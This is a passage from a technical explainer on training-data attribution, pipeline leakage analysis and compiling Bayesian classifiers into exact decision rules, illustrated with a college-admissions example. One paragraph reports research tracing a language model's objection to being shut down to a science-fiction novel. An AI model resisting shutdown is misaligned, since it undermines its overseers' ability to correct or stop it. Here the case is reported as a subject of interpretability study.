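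A single neuron trained with many passes through the data in small steps makes much the same decisions whatever the order of the examples or the starting weights. This is not assured for networks with inner layers, where the update to a weight in an early layer depends on the current weights in later layers. Almost every example therefore changes almost every weight, by an amount that depends on what the network has already learned. Developers also start these networks from random weights, because identical neurons in a layer would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. As a result, two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and different decisions for some inputs.

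Engineers can still make a training run repeatable. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* treats this as a design choice, because computers are deterministic. Kroll and colleagues describe the standard technique, which is to generate all the program's random numbers from one starting value, the seed. An engineer who has kept the seed, the data and the exact software can repeat the training and confirm that it produces the same weights. The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls this sort of knowledge "run transparency". According to *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, she argues that people can have it without understanding the algorithm, and can understand the algorithm without having it.

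Repeating the run also doesn't show how much each record affected the weights. To find out how 31 exam results affected a network, the engineer would have to change them and retrain the network, or estimate their effect with a method such as influence functions.

### Configuration files and databases

Conventional software also depends on data. Kroll and colleagues mention programming languages in which a configuration file can alter what a statement means, and a configuration error that caused an Airbus A400M military transport plane to crash. They also note that a program that consults a changing database may behave differently from one run to the next. The college's hand-written program could read the exam's pass mark from a settings file, and editing that file would then change who gets in without changing the code. So the unchanged code in the 31-record example doesn't by itself distinguish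 learned models from conventional software.

The college could keep the classifier's nine probabilities in a settings file, but they would still differ from a pass mark in how they got there. An administrator sets a pass mark to achieve a particular effect, whereas nobody recorded the 31 exam results in order to change the policy on poor grades. The pass mark setting also has a name, and a program slicer can find the lines that use it.

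Databases also usually differ from training data in what each record affects. A conventional program normally looks up an applicant's record to decide about that applicant, and an entry in a spam filter's blacklist blocks messages from one address. In training, one person's record helps to set the rule for everyone else. Some cases are borderline, such as an insurer's table of premiums calculated from past claims. A program that reads its prices from that table is in effect using a small learned model, even if the rest of its code is conventional.

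### Mapping the training pipeline

The pipeline is the code that gathers records, prepares them and starts the training. People usually write it as ordinary instructions, so dependency tracing works on it much as it does on other rule-based software.

*A Data Source Dependency Analysis Framework for Large Scale Data Science Projects* (Boué, Kunireddy and Subotić, 2022) describes a tool that Microsoft's engineers use to find out which data each model depends on. They need it because a late or altered table can make a model fail even if its code is unchanged. A modest-sized data science organisation might have to track about 250 tables and 2,500 columns.

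The tool analyses the pipeline without running it. For each variable, it keeps a list of the columns whose data may have reached that variable. When the code reads a file into a variable, the list includes all the file's columns, and when the code selects some of them, the list shrinks to those. If the code calls an unfamiliar function, the tool treats the result as depending on everything the function received. The columns listed for the data used in the training instruction are the model's sources. If one of those sources is another model's output, the tool also traces that model's pipeline. The tool mapped each of 31 models in under a second and found between 2 and 1,591 sources per model.

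For the college, a map like this could show that training used the four facts and the past decisions but not the postcode. But the map would be the same whether 105 or 136 of the rejected applicants had passed the exam, because it contains the column names but not the values in them.

Data provenance, a record of where data came from and how it was processed, can fill part of this gap. Some tools record provenance while the pipeline runs, so they can capture the actual values. Boué and colleagues chose not to do this because it requires extra logging and they only needed to know the sources. Auditors also need to be able to trust the record. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are easy to rewrite and propose cryptographic commitments instead. The operator publishes a short code computed from a file, which keeps the contents secret but lets an inspector check later that nobody has altered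 them. If the college published a commitment to its training records in advance, it could not change 31 exam results afterwards without an inspector being able to detect it.

### Test data that leaks into training

Pipeline analysis can also show whether a model's reported accuracy is trustworthy. Developers set some records aside to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on. If information from those records leaks into training, the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

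*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with random data. Its example program generates 200 cases, each with a random label and a random number in each of 10,000 columns, so no model should do better than about 50 per cent. The program picks the 25 columns that best match the labels, then sets some cases aside for testing and trains on the rest. The reported accuracy is 76 per cent. Some of the 10,000 columns will match the labels by chance, and because the program chose among them using all 200 cases, the match extends to the test cases. Setting the test cases aside before choosing the columns would solve the problem.

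Yang and colleagues built a static analysis to detect such leaks. It resembles Denning and Denning's check for confidential data, but here the test records are the secret, and the trained model must not depend on them. The tool follows datasets through the code and separates operations that treat each row on its own from those that combine rows, such as taking an average. It reports a leak if a value that combines test rows with others reaches the training instruction. It also reports models trained directly on test rows, and cases where developers used the same test data repeatedly and kept no fresh data for a final test. Repeated use is a problem because someone who tries ten models and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test data to choose the model.

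The tool reported at least one leak in 29.6 per cent of 107,603 public notebooks, documents in which data scientists combine code with its results. The share was 33 per cent for coursework, and even for tutorials it was 16.2 per cent. When the researchers checked a random sample of 100 notebooks by hand, 40 of the tool's 41 reports were correct, but it missed 19 other leaks, so the true share is probably higher. People found the task difficult too, and the researchers had to correct their own labels for seven of the 100 notebooks.

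This tool makes the opposite trade-off to a slicer's. For example, it assumes that when a program splits a dataset in two, the parts don't overlap. This assumption is almost always true and avoids false alarms, but it makes the analysis unsound, so a clean result doesn't prove that there are no leaks. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the leaks had inflated the scores. They note that leaks during data preparation often have only a marginal effect.

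More recent tools try to correct or prevent leaks. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) detects leaks within a widely used code editor and can rewrite a notebook to remove them. Notebook users can run blocks of code in any order, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes how the wrong order can itself cause a leak. Some tools therefore trace data through the blocks in the order they ran. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 648 published papers with leakage errors, in 30 scientific fields. It argues that finding errors afterwards is not enough when language models and other automated systems write pipelines at machine speed, and that the software should block leaking steps before they run.

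All of these methods require the pipeline's code, which outsiders often don't have. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) tests the trained model for leaked benchmark problems. In one test, the researchers further trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model that writes programs, on a quarter of the problems from two benchmarks. They then examined two of these problems that the model had previously failed. It now solved one and still failed the other, but its code for both had become more like the official solution. Their method correctly identified both problems as leaked, while none of the existing methods in the comparison caught the one the model had learned to solve. The method still infers leaks from the model's behaviour, whereas someone with the training records could look the problems up.

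## Tracing a model's output back to training examples

A slicer could in principle trace the admissions neuron's decisions back through its weights to the training run that set them. Each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so the slice would include every record the program had read. This slice would be correct, since every record helped set the weights, but a rejected applicant would learn nothing from a list of all 1,000 past applicants.

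A more useful question is what the model would have output if a particular record had not been in its training data. Methods that try to answer this are called training data attribution.

### Leaving one record out

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. An engineer deletes one record, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and compares the new output with the old one. Retraining the naive Bayes classifier only requires subtracting from a few counts. A neural network needs a complete training run for each deleted record, so testing every document in a training set of a billion would take a billion runs.

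The Shapley value gives a fuller measure of a record's effect by averaging it over every possible combination of the other records, but it takes even more computation. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average requires $2^n$ training runs for $n$ records, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets.

### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training record. It adapts the influence function, a tool from statistics that gives the effect of changing a record's weight in the training data very slightly. Extrapolating from that small change gives an estimate for deleting the record.

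The derivation starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a record. $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on record $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $n$ records. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradient $\nabla R$, which is the slope of the average loss in each parameter, is zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the average loss.

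Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The lowest point moves by some small amount $\Delta$, and the slope of the new total must be zero there:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

For a small move, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)$ is approximately $H\Delta$. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $R$, which measure how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. We can also replace $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)$ with $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, because the difference is small and $\varepsilon$ makes it smaller still. Solving for the move gives

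$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each record has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$. An output $f$ then changes by its own gradient times the move in the parameters:

$$f_{\text{without }z}-f\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of the loss measures how sensitive the record's loss is to small changes in the parameters at the end of training. It tends to be large for records that the model predicts badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other records by limiting parameter shifts that would make the model much worse at predicting them. The gradient of the output measures how much the result of interest responds to a shift in the parameters. Researchers usually choose the model's loss on one test example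 as that result.

To see the formula at work, suppose the admissions neuron had no weights, only a bias $b$. It would give every applicant the same probability of admission, $p = 1/(1+e^{-b})$. After training on 300 admitted and 700 rejected applicants, $p$ would be 0.3. Now delete one admitted applicant:

- The gradient of the loss on this record is $p-1$, or −0.7 (the same error term as in gradient descent).
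- The Hessian is $p(1-p)$, or 0.21.
- The output is $p$ itself, and its gradient is also $p(1-p)$, or 0.21.

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 0.21\times\frac{1}{0.21}\times(-0.7)=-0.0007$$

The estimated new probability is 0.2993. Retraining gives 299/999, which agrees to within a millionth. Deleting a rejected applicant instead would raise the probability by only 0.0003, because the model already predicts rejections better than admissions.

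Koh and Liang used influence scores to debug a model trained to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 patients, of whom only 24 were young children. The researchers deliberately removed 20 of these children, leaving three who had returned and one who had not, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Reading its parameters did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers computed influence scores for one of the mistakes, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

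### Deep networks

That hospital model was effectively a single neuron, and its loss has one lowest point, as the derivation requires. The loss of a network with inner layers has many low points, and training often stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian's size also becomes a practical problem, because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

Koh and Liang worked around both difficulties with approximations and tested them on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found fairly accurate estimates in shallow networks, but frequent errors in deep and wide ones and very imprecise estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The quality of the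 estimates also depended on the test example and the weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, among other things.

Researchers have replied in two ways. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the earlier experiments and the procedures used to validate the estimates, since a bad test can make a good estimate look wrong. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that in deep networks the formula estimates how the network would adjust to a reweighted example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions, which differs from retraining. This explains the mathematics but is little help to anyone who wants to know what would have happened without the example.

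Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accepted this more local target and used an approximation to the Hessian called EK-FAC to scale the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One reply they traced was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

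The large model may have learned its objection from science fiction, but nobody retrained it without the novel to check. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, and they checked their estimates against the local adjustment rather than against retraining.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

*Datamodels (2022)* uses retraining instead of calculus. The researchers trained networks on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and fitted a simple formula to the results. The formula assigns a number to each training image and predicts a network's output by adding up the numbers for the images in its training set. On new subsets, the predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset.

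Fitting the formula takes many training runs. *TRAK* (2023) approximates the result with a few trained networks, by treating each one as linear near its final parameters and compressing its gradients with random projections. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these shortcuts for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The linear approximation causes substantial errors but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones, though too much compression can destroy that separation.

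Researchers commonly compare such methods by their linear datamodeling score. They remove random subsets of the training data, often 1 per cent at a time, retrain the model without each subset, and record how the output changes. They also predict each change by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 1 means the predictions put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. By this measure, the older methods do poorly on neural networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that the best of them scored about 0.25 on an image network.

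### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method scored 0.96 on the same network. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation from the weight of each example to the final output, and finds exactly how the output responds to a small change in each weight. It does not assume that training ends at a lowest point of the loss. The program works backwards through the run, calculating at each step how a change in the parameters then would have affected the final output, and how much each example in that step moved the parameters. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all steps.

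The two updates in the previous section, first on a rejected applicant's record and then on an admitted one's, show why the whole run matters. After both updates, someone with only work experience and good grades had a score of about 0.007. The rejected applicant's record directly lowered that score by 0.1. It also increased the neuron's error on the admitted applicant, which made the next update larger and raised the score by about 0.0075. The total effect was about −0.0925, so the method predicts a score of 0.100 if the college deletes the rejected applicant's record. Running only the update on the admitted applicant's record gives exactly 0.1.

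Quirke and colleagues later built MAGIC and several other methods into an open-source library and compared them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on Wikipedia text. They then retrained it 400 times with parts of that text missing.

| Method | Part of the training run it uses | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update | 0.983 |
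| SOURCE | A few segments, each treated as uniform | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model only | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model only, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC has also worked on larger models, though only for fine-tuning. Ilyas and Engstrom report a score of 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where the older methods did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with seven billion parameters to find the words from which it had learned about dangerous biology. When they removed the 10 per cent of words with the highest scores and retrained the model, its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent. Both teams trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original model unchanged.

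For each output someone wants to explain, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single output, this can be much less than older methods need, which took 20 to 100 times as long on CIFAR-10. But the older methods need hardly any more computation for additional outputs, while MAGIC needs another pass through the training run for each one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring combinations of outputs in a single pass. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, its method scored 0.45 on an image network and 0.55 on a language model with 92 million parameters. The exact method used 500 passes and was roughly twice as accurate, scoring 0.91 and 0.995.

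Methods that follow the training run but need less computation can also go wrong by modelling the wrong kind of update. Most assume plain gradient descent, while developers generally train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and tested it by leaving one example out of one update and continuing the run. Depending on the learning rate, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy was worst with large learning rates, and in smaller networks it also fell when many updates followed the missing example, because small errors accumulate.

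### Long training runs

Even MAGIC fails in pretraining, which starts from random weights, rather than the working model used in fine-tuning, and takes a huge number of updates. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they worked backwards through all 30,518 updates of an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers grew until 44.7 per cent of the scores were no longer finite. Capping the numbers fixed the overflow, but the predictions still scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

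The method worked much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, scores over four stretches of 100 updates each were between 0.86 and 0.99. The researchers can therefore say which examples mattered while the model was starting to solve a type of problem, but not which examples in the entire run produced the ability.

Small models might stand in for large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data affects models consistently across scale, and uses TRAK scores for 80 million examples to choose training data for a larger model. But Grosse and colleagues saw a change from shared words to shared themes between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, so small models may be unreliable stand-ins. Checking this directly would require retraining large models many times, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and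 colleagues, 2026) calls computationally prohibitive. Claims about which pretraining documents shaped a large commercial model's answer therefore currently have much weaker support than MAGIC's near-perfect scores might suggest.

### Different runs, different scores

Training is partly random, so attribution scores can vary from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TRAK and an older method called TracIn all give inconsistent scores when researchers only shuffle the data. In one comparison, the same example received a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between runs with different random seeds, with correlations below 0.09.

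Ilyas and Engstrom argue that the scores are not noise, because an example can matter in one training run and not in another. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, then predict what would have happened to that particular model if its training data had been different. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues instead predict how removing data would change the range of outputs that repeated training runs could produce. An example might leave the average output the same but make the outputs vary much more between runs.

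The choice depends on who wants the explanation. A rejected applicant is complaining about the model that rejected her, so a score for that training run is appropriate, even if another run would have given a different score. A college deciding whether to collect better records before it retrains needs to know what usually happens across runs. Broad patterns may be safer to rely on here, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments the *types* of text with the largest scores stayed the same from run to run.

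### Groups of examples

The training data for the college's naive Bayes classifier includes nine admitted applicants with poor grades. Deleting any one of them would lower the odds of admission for the applicant in the previous section from 1.29 to about 1.15, and she would still get in. Deleting three would get her rejected. Even exact leave-one-out retraining would miss this, because no single deletion among the nine changes the decision.

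Adding up individual effects works well in that case, because each deletion takes away about the same amount, but it works less well when the change is large. In the neuron that has only a bias, the influence function predicts that deleting 200 of the 300 admitted applicants will lower the probability of admission from 0.3 to 0.16, while retraining gives 100/800, or 0.125. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that predicted and actual group effects were nevertheless correlated. Even exact scores become less reliable as more data is removed. When Chen and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the images instead of 1 per cent, the exact method's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

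Redundant examples are harder to trace. If fifty documents state the same fact, a model may still reproduce it when trained without any one of them, so each document's effect is close to zero even though the fifty together are the only source. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which retrained 270 small language models to test its attributions for grammar, acknowledges that its scores may miss this kind of redundancy. Lee and colleagues found that scores for worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero, because helpful and harmful ones largely cancelled out. Yet when they withheld all of these examples over a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they withheld the same amount of text at random.

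Yu and colleagues measured how repeating a fact in the training data affects the search for its source. They taught a language model with four billion parameters invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when each had fifty. This is partly because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, so the words that state a well-learned fact seem to have no influence. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. A plain word-matching search also did well throughout, because the invented names were easy to spot.

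The linear datamodeling score can hide such failures, since a random 1 per cent of the data will rarely contain all the copies of anything. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes this objection to adding up individual effects in general. An artist who wants to know whether a model learned from her work needs to know the effect of removing all of it. Her pictures probably resemble one another, so adding up the effects of removing each one could give the wrong answer.

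Gunn's alternative resembles program analysis. It treats training as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of basic operations, and tracks how examples interact as well as their separate effects. Gunn proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small, though the computation required grows roughly fourfold each time the error halves. The proof requires that interactions weaken quickly enough as they involve more examples. Gunn has checked this condition only on a minimal language model called microgpt, so we don't yet know whether large models meet it. *GRASP* (2026) also goes beyond scoring individual examples by predicting the usefulness of whole subsets of pretraining data, but it has no comparable proof.

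### From the records to the rule

When attribution works, it helps explain why a model learned the rule it did. The four children in the training data explain why the hospital model was wrong about other children, and putting the missing 20 back is a possible remedy.

Tracing an output to training examples does not by itself explain how the model computes it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) asks for separate evidence of which data contributed and of how the data shapes the model's computation. It also mentions studies in which influential documents supported a factual answer without stating the fact. A reader would have to guess what the model had learned from these documents.

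The same gap exists for the admissions neuron. Perfect attribution could identify the past applicants whose records kept the exam's weight at 1 instead of 2, but it would not show that work experience and good grades together are enough for admission.

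## Turning Bayesian network classifiers into exact rules

People who consider neural networks opaque often consider Bayesian networks transparent. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm receives no information about race but accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they argue, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, they write, are "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so an auditor might discover that the algorithm was using the addresses of applicants who had lived in very poor areas.

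MIRI's blog post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) calls this view generally accepted but true only up to a point. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't correspond to familiar concepts may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

"Transparent" could mean that an auditor can read the model's graph and tables, or that she knows its decision function, which gives the decision for every possible applicant. She can calculate any single decision from the graph and tables, but she may still not know the decision function.

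### Sixteen decisions from nine probabilities

Shih and colleagues specify the college's naive Bayes classifier with two error rates for each fact, as if the fact were a test for admission. The false positive rate is the share of rejected applicants who have the fact, and the false negative rate is the share of admitted applicants who lack it.

| Fact | False positive rate | False negative rate | Factor if yes | Factor if no |
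|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.60 | 0.044 |
| First-time applicant (F) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.375 |
| Entrance exam passed (E) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| Good grades (G) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

The factors come from the error rates, as they did for the exam in the example with 1,000 past applicants. Having work experience multiplies the odds of admission by 0.96/0.10, or 9.6, and lacking it multiplies them by 0.04/0.90, or about 0.044. The ninth probability is the prior, the probability of admission before the classifier uses any facts about the applicant. The prior is 0.30, so the starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.4286. The threshold is a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1.

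An applicant with only work experience and good grades has odds of

$$0.4286\times 9.60\times 0.375\times 0.706\times 8.82\approx 9.60$$

which is a probability of 9.60/10.60, or 0.906, so the college admits her. The rejected applicant from the first section has only the exam and good grades in his favour. His odds are

$$0.4286\times 0.044\times 0.375\times 2.67\times 8.82\approx 0.17$$

which is a probability of 0.144. Here are all sixteen decisions, with the sufficient reasons for each:

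| Facts the applicant has | Probability | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | Reject | no W + no F; no W + no E; no W + no G; no F + no G; no E + no G |
| G | 0.0426 | Reject | no W + no F; no W + no E |
| E | 0.0006 | Reject | no W + no F; no W + no G; no F + no G |
| E, G | 0.1438 | Reject | no W + no F |
| F | 0.0016 | Reject | no W + no E; no W + no G; no E + no G |
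| F, G | 0.2933 | Reject | no W + no E |
| F, E | 0.0060 | Reject | no W + no G |
| F, E, G | 0.6105 | Admit | F + E + G |
| W | 0.0354 | Reject | no F + no G; no E + no G |
| W, G | 0.9057 | Admit | W + G |
| W, E | 0.1218 | Reject | no F + no G |
| W, E, G | 0.9732 | Admit | W + G |
| W, F | 0.2552 | Reject | no E + no G |
| W, F, G | 0.9890 | Admit | W + G |
| W, F, E | 0.5642 | Admit | W + F + E |
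| W, F, E, G | 0.9971 | Admit | W + G; W + F + E; F + E + G |

The admitted applicants are exactly the six who satisfy at least one line of the college's rule.

An auditor who read only the graph and the error rates could easily miss this rule. If the college raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.90, only the four applicants with both work experience and good grades would still get in, so the exam and first-time status would no longer affect any decision. Yet the graph would still have an arrow to each of them, and their error rates would not change.

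Besides the three sufficient reasons for admission, there are five for rejection, each a pair of missing facts. The only pair that isn't enough for rejection is first-time status and the exam. An applicant is therefore admitted if they lack at most one fact, or if they lack only those two.

Sufficient reasons also help in finding minimum changes, because a change can overturn a decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason for that decision. An applicant who has only good grades is rejected for two sufficient reasons, and both include her lack of work experience. She would get in if she had work experience, or if she were a first-time applicant and had also passed the exam. Darwiche counts both changes as minimal because neither includes an unnecessary step, but only getting work experience is a minimum change, meaning one that alters the fewest facts.

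### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

Listing every applicant is impractical for larger classifiers, so researchers compile, or translate, these classifiers into a form that gives the same decisions but is easier to analyse. One such form is the ordered decision diagram, a flowchart that goes through the features in a fixed order and ends in a decision. It resembles a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin.

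The compiler expands the diagram by one feature, merges branches that will lead to the same decisions, and repeats this until it has used all the features. For the college, suppose it starts with work experience. The odds become 4.11 for a yes and 0.019 for a no. In either case, the three remaining facts form a smaller naive Bayes classifier, or sub-classifier, with the same factors as before but different starting odds. Expanding these by grades gives four sub-classifiers:

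- With work experience and good grades, the odds are 36.3. They stay above 1 whatever the other two facts are, so the college always admits.
- With work experience but poor grades, the odds are 0.139. The college admits only first-time applicants who passed the exam.
- With good grades but no work experience, the odds are 0.168. Again, the college admits only first-time applicants who passed the exam.
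- With neither, the odds are 0.0006, and the college always rejects.

The compiler merges the branches for applicants who have just one of work experience and good grades, because their sub-classifiers make the same decisions. The finished diagram has five questions, while a full decision tree would have fifteen:

```
1  W?   yes: go to 2    no: go to 3
2  G?   yes: admit      no: go to 4
3  G?   yes: go to 4    no: reject
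4  F?   yes: go to 5    no: reject
5  E?   yes: admit      no: reject
```

The compiler uses a method from *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* to recognise equivalent sub-classifiers without comparing all their decisions. After finishing each sub-classifier, it calculates the range of starting odds that would give the same decisions. For the sub-classifier that starts at 0.139, this range runs from 0.107 up to 0.405. Below 0.107, even a first-time applicant who passed the exam would be rejected, and from 0.405 upwards, a first-time applicant who failed it would be admitted. When the compiler reaches the sub-classifier that starts at 0.168, which is within this range, it reuses the earlier result.

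The order of the features affects the size of the diagram. With the order W, F, E, G, the college's diagram would have six questions.

### How large the diagrams get

Merging keeps the diagram far smaller than the full table. After *k* of *n* yes/no features, there are at most $2^k$ sub-classifiers, one for each combination of answers. These sub-classifiers differ only in their starting odds. As the starting odds rise, each of the $2^{n-k}$ combinations of the remaining features switches from rejection to admission at most once, so there are also at most $2^{n-k}+1$ different sub-classifiers. The first limit is small near the top of the diagram and the second is small near the bottom, so the diagram is widest about halfway down. For features with at most *b* values, the number of nodes grows no faster than $b^{n/2}$, and the compilation time no faster than $n\,b^{n/2}$.

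For 30 yes/no features, a full table would have more than a billion rows, while a diagram built by this method has at most 98,317 nodes. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* reports an average of about 50,000 nodes for randomly generated classifiers when the order of the features is well chosen. A classifier trained on real mushroom data, with 22 features, many of them with more than two values, and about 100 trillion possible inputs, had a diagram of 43,638 nodes.

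The limit is still exponential, and Shih and colleagues proved that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes. A compiler that was fast on every naive Bayes classifier would also make it possible to quickly solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses one of these, number partitioning, which is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total.

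The classifier has one yes/no feature for each number in the list. A yes adds the number to the logarithm of the odds, and a no subtracts it. The prior is one half, so this total starts at zero. Each input divides the numbers into two groups, and its total is zero if the groups balance. Swapping every yes and no reverses the total's sign, so exactly half of the inputs have a total above zero if no balanced division exists, and fewer than half do if one exists. Those inputs can be counted quickly once the diagram is complete, so a fast compiler would provide a fast way to solve the original problem.

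### Using the diagram, or doing without it

With a compiled diagram, an auditor can answer questions about all inputs in time that depends on the size of the diagram, not on the number of inputs. She can count the inputs that lead to admission, check whether the classifier is monotone, or find every input on which two classifiers disagree. For example, she could compile the classifier before and after the 31 exam results that removed a line from the college's rule, and discover that the change affected exactly one kind of applicant. She could also check whether rounding the probabilities would change any decision.

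Shih and colleagues took a classifier that predicts from 16 votes whether a member of the US House of Representatives is a Republican or a Democrat, and compiled it into a diagram with 630 nodes. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, and even the shortest two contained nine votes each. They also found that, if his no votes stayed the same, he needed only three of his yes votes to be classified as a Republican: those on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. He could have reversed his other four yes votes without changing the result. This explanation is much easier to understand, but it depends on the nine no votes that it leaves out.

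*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find one shortest sufficient reason without a diagram, by sorting the facts by how much each multiplies the odds. For the applicant who has all four facts in her favor, the program starts from the worst case, in which she has none and her odds are 0.00017. Restoring good grades multiplies the odds by about 262, work experience by 216, first-time status by 9.3 and the exam by 3.8. The program restores the facts with the largest effects first, so good grades raise her odds to 0.044 and work experience then raises them to 9.6. Since this is above 1 even without the other two facts, good grades and work experience are a shortest sufficient reason.

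This takes little more time than sorting the list. By contrast, a compiler tested in the same study finished only 9 of 37 naive Bayes classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The test was somewhat unfavourable to the compiler, which accepted only yes/no features, so Marques-Silva and colleagues had to split features with more values into several. How hard it is to find such reasons varies greatly between kinds of model. The sorting method relies on each fact having a fixed effect on the odds, but in a general Bayesian network, the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

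### Networks with variables in between

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends compilation beyond naive Bayes. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a faster method that also handles more than two possible decisions.

The method begins with a jointree, which is a tree of overlapping groups of the network's variables. Each variable appears with all its parents in at least one group, and a variable that belongs to two groups also belongs to every group on the path between them. The variables shared by two neighbouring groups form a separator. If we know their values, learning the values of variables on one side of the separator gives us no more information about those on the other.

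Suppose the college adds motivation to its network as a hidden variable, with an arrow from the decision to motivation and arrows from motivation to the exam and grades. Motivation then separates the exam and grades from the rest of the network. For an applicant who has never worked and has applied before, the network might give these joint probabilities:

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 0.010 | 0.060 |
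| Not motivated | 0.001 | 0.400 |

Rejection is more likely in both rows. The exam and grades can change how much weight each row gets, but not which column is larger within a row. No exam result or grades would get him in, so the method can stop here. If the first row were 0.080 and 0.060, it would have to go on to the exam and grades.

In general, let $u$ be the features the method has already considered, $v$ the remaining features and $s$ the separator's values. For a complete input $x$,

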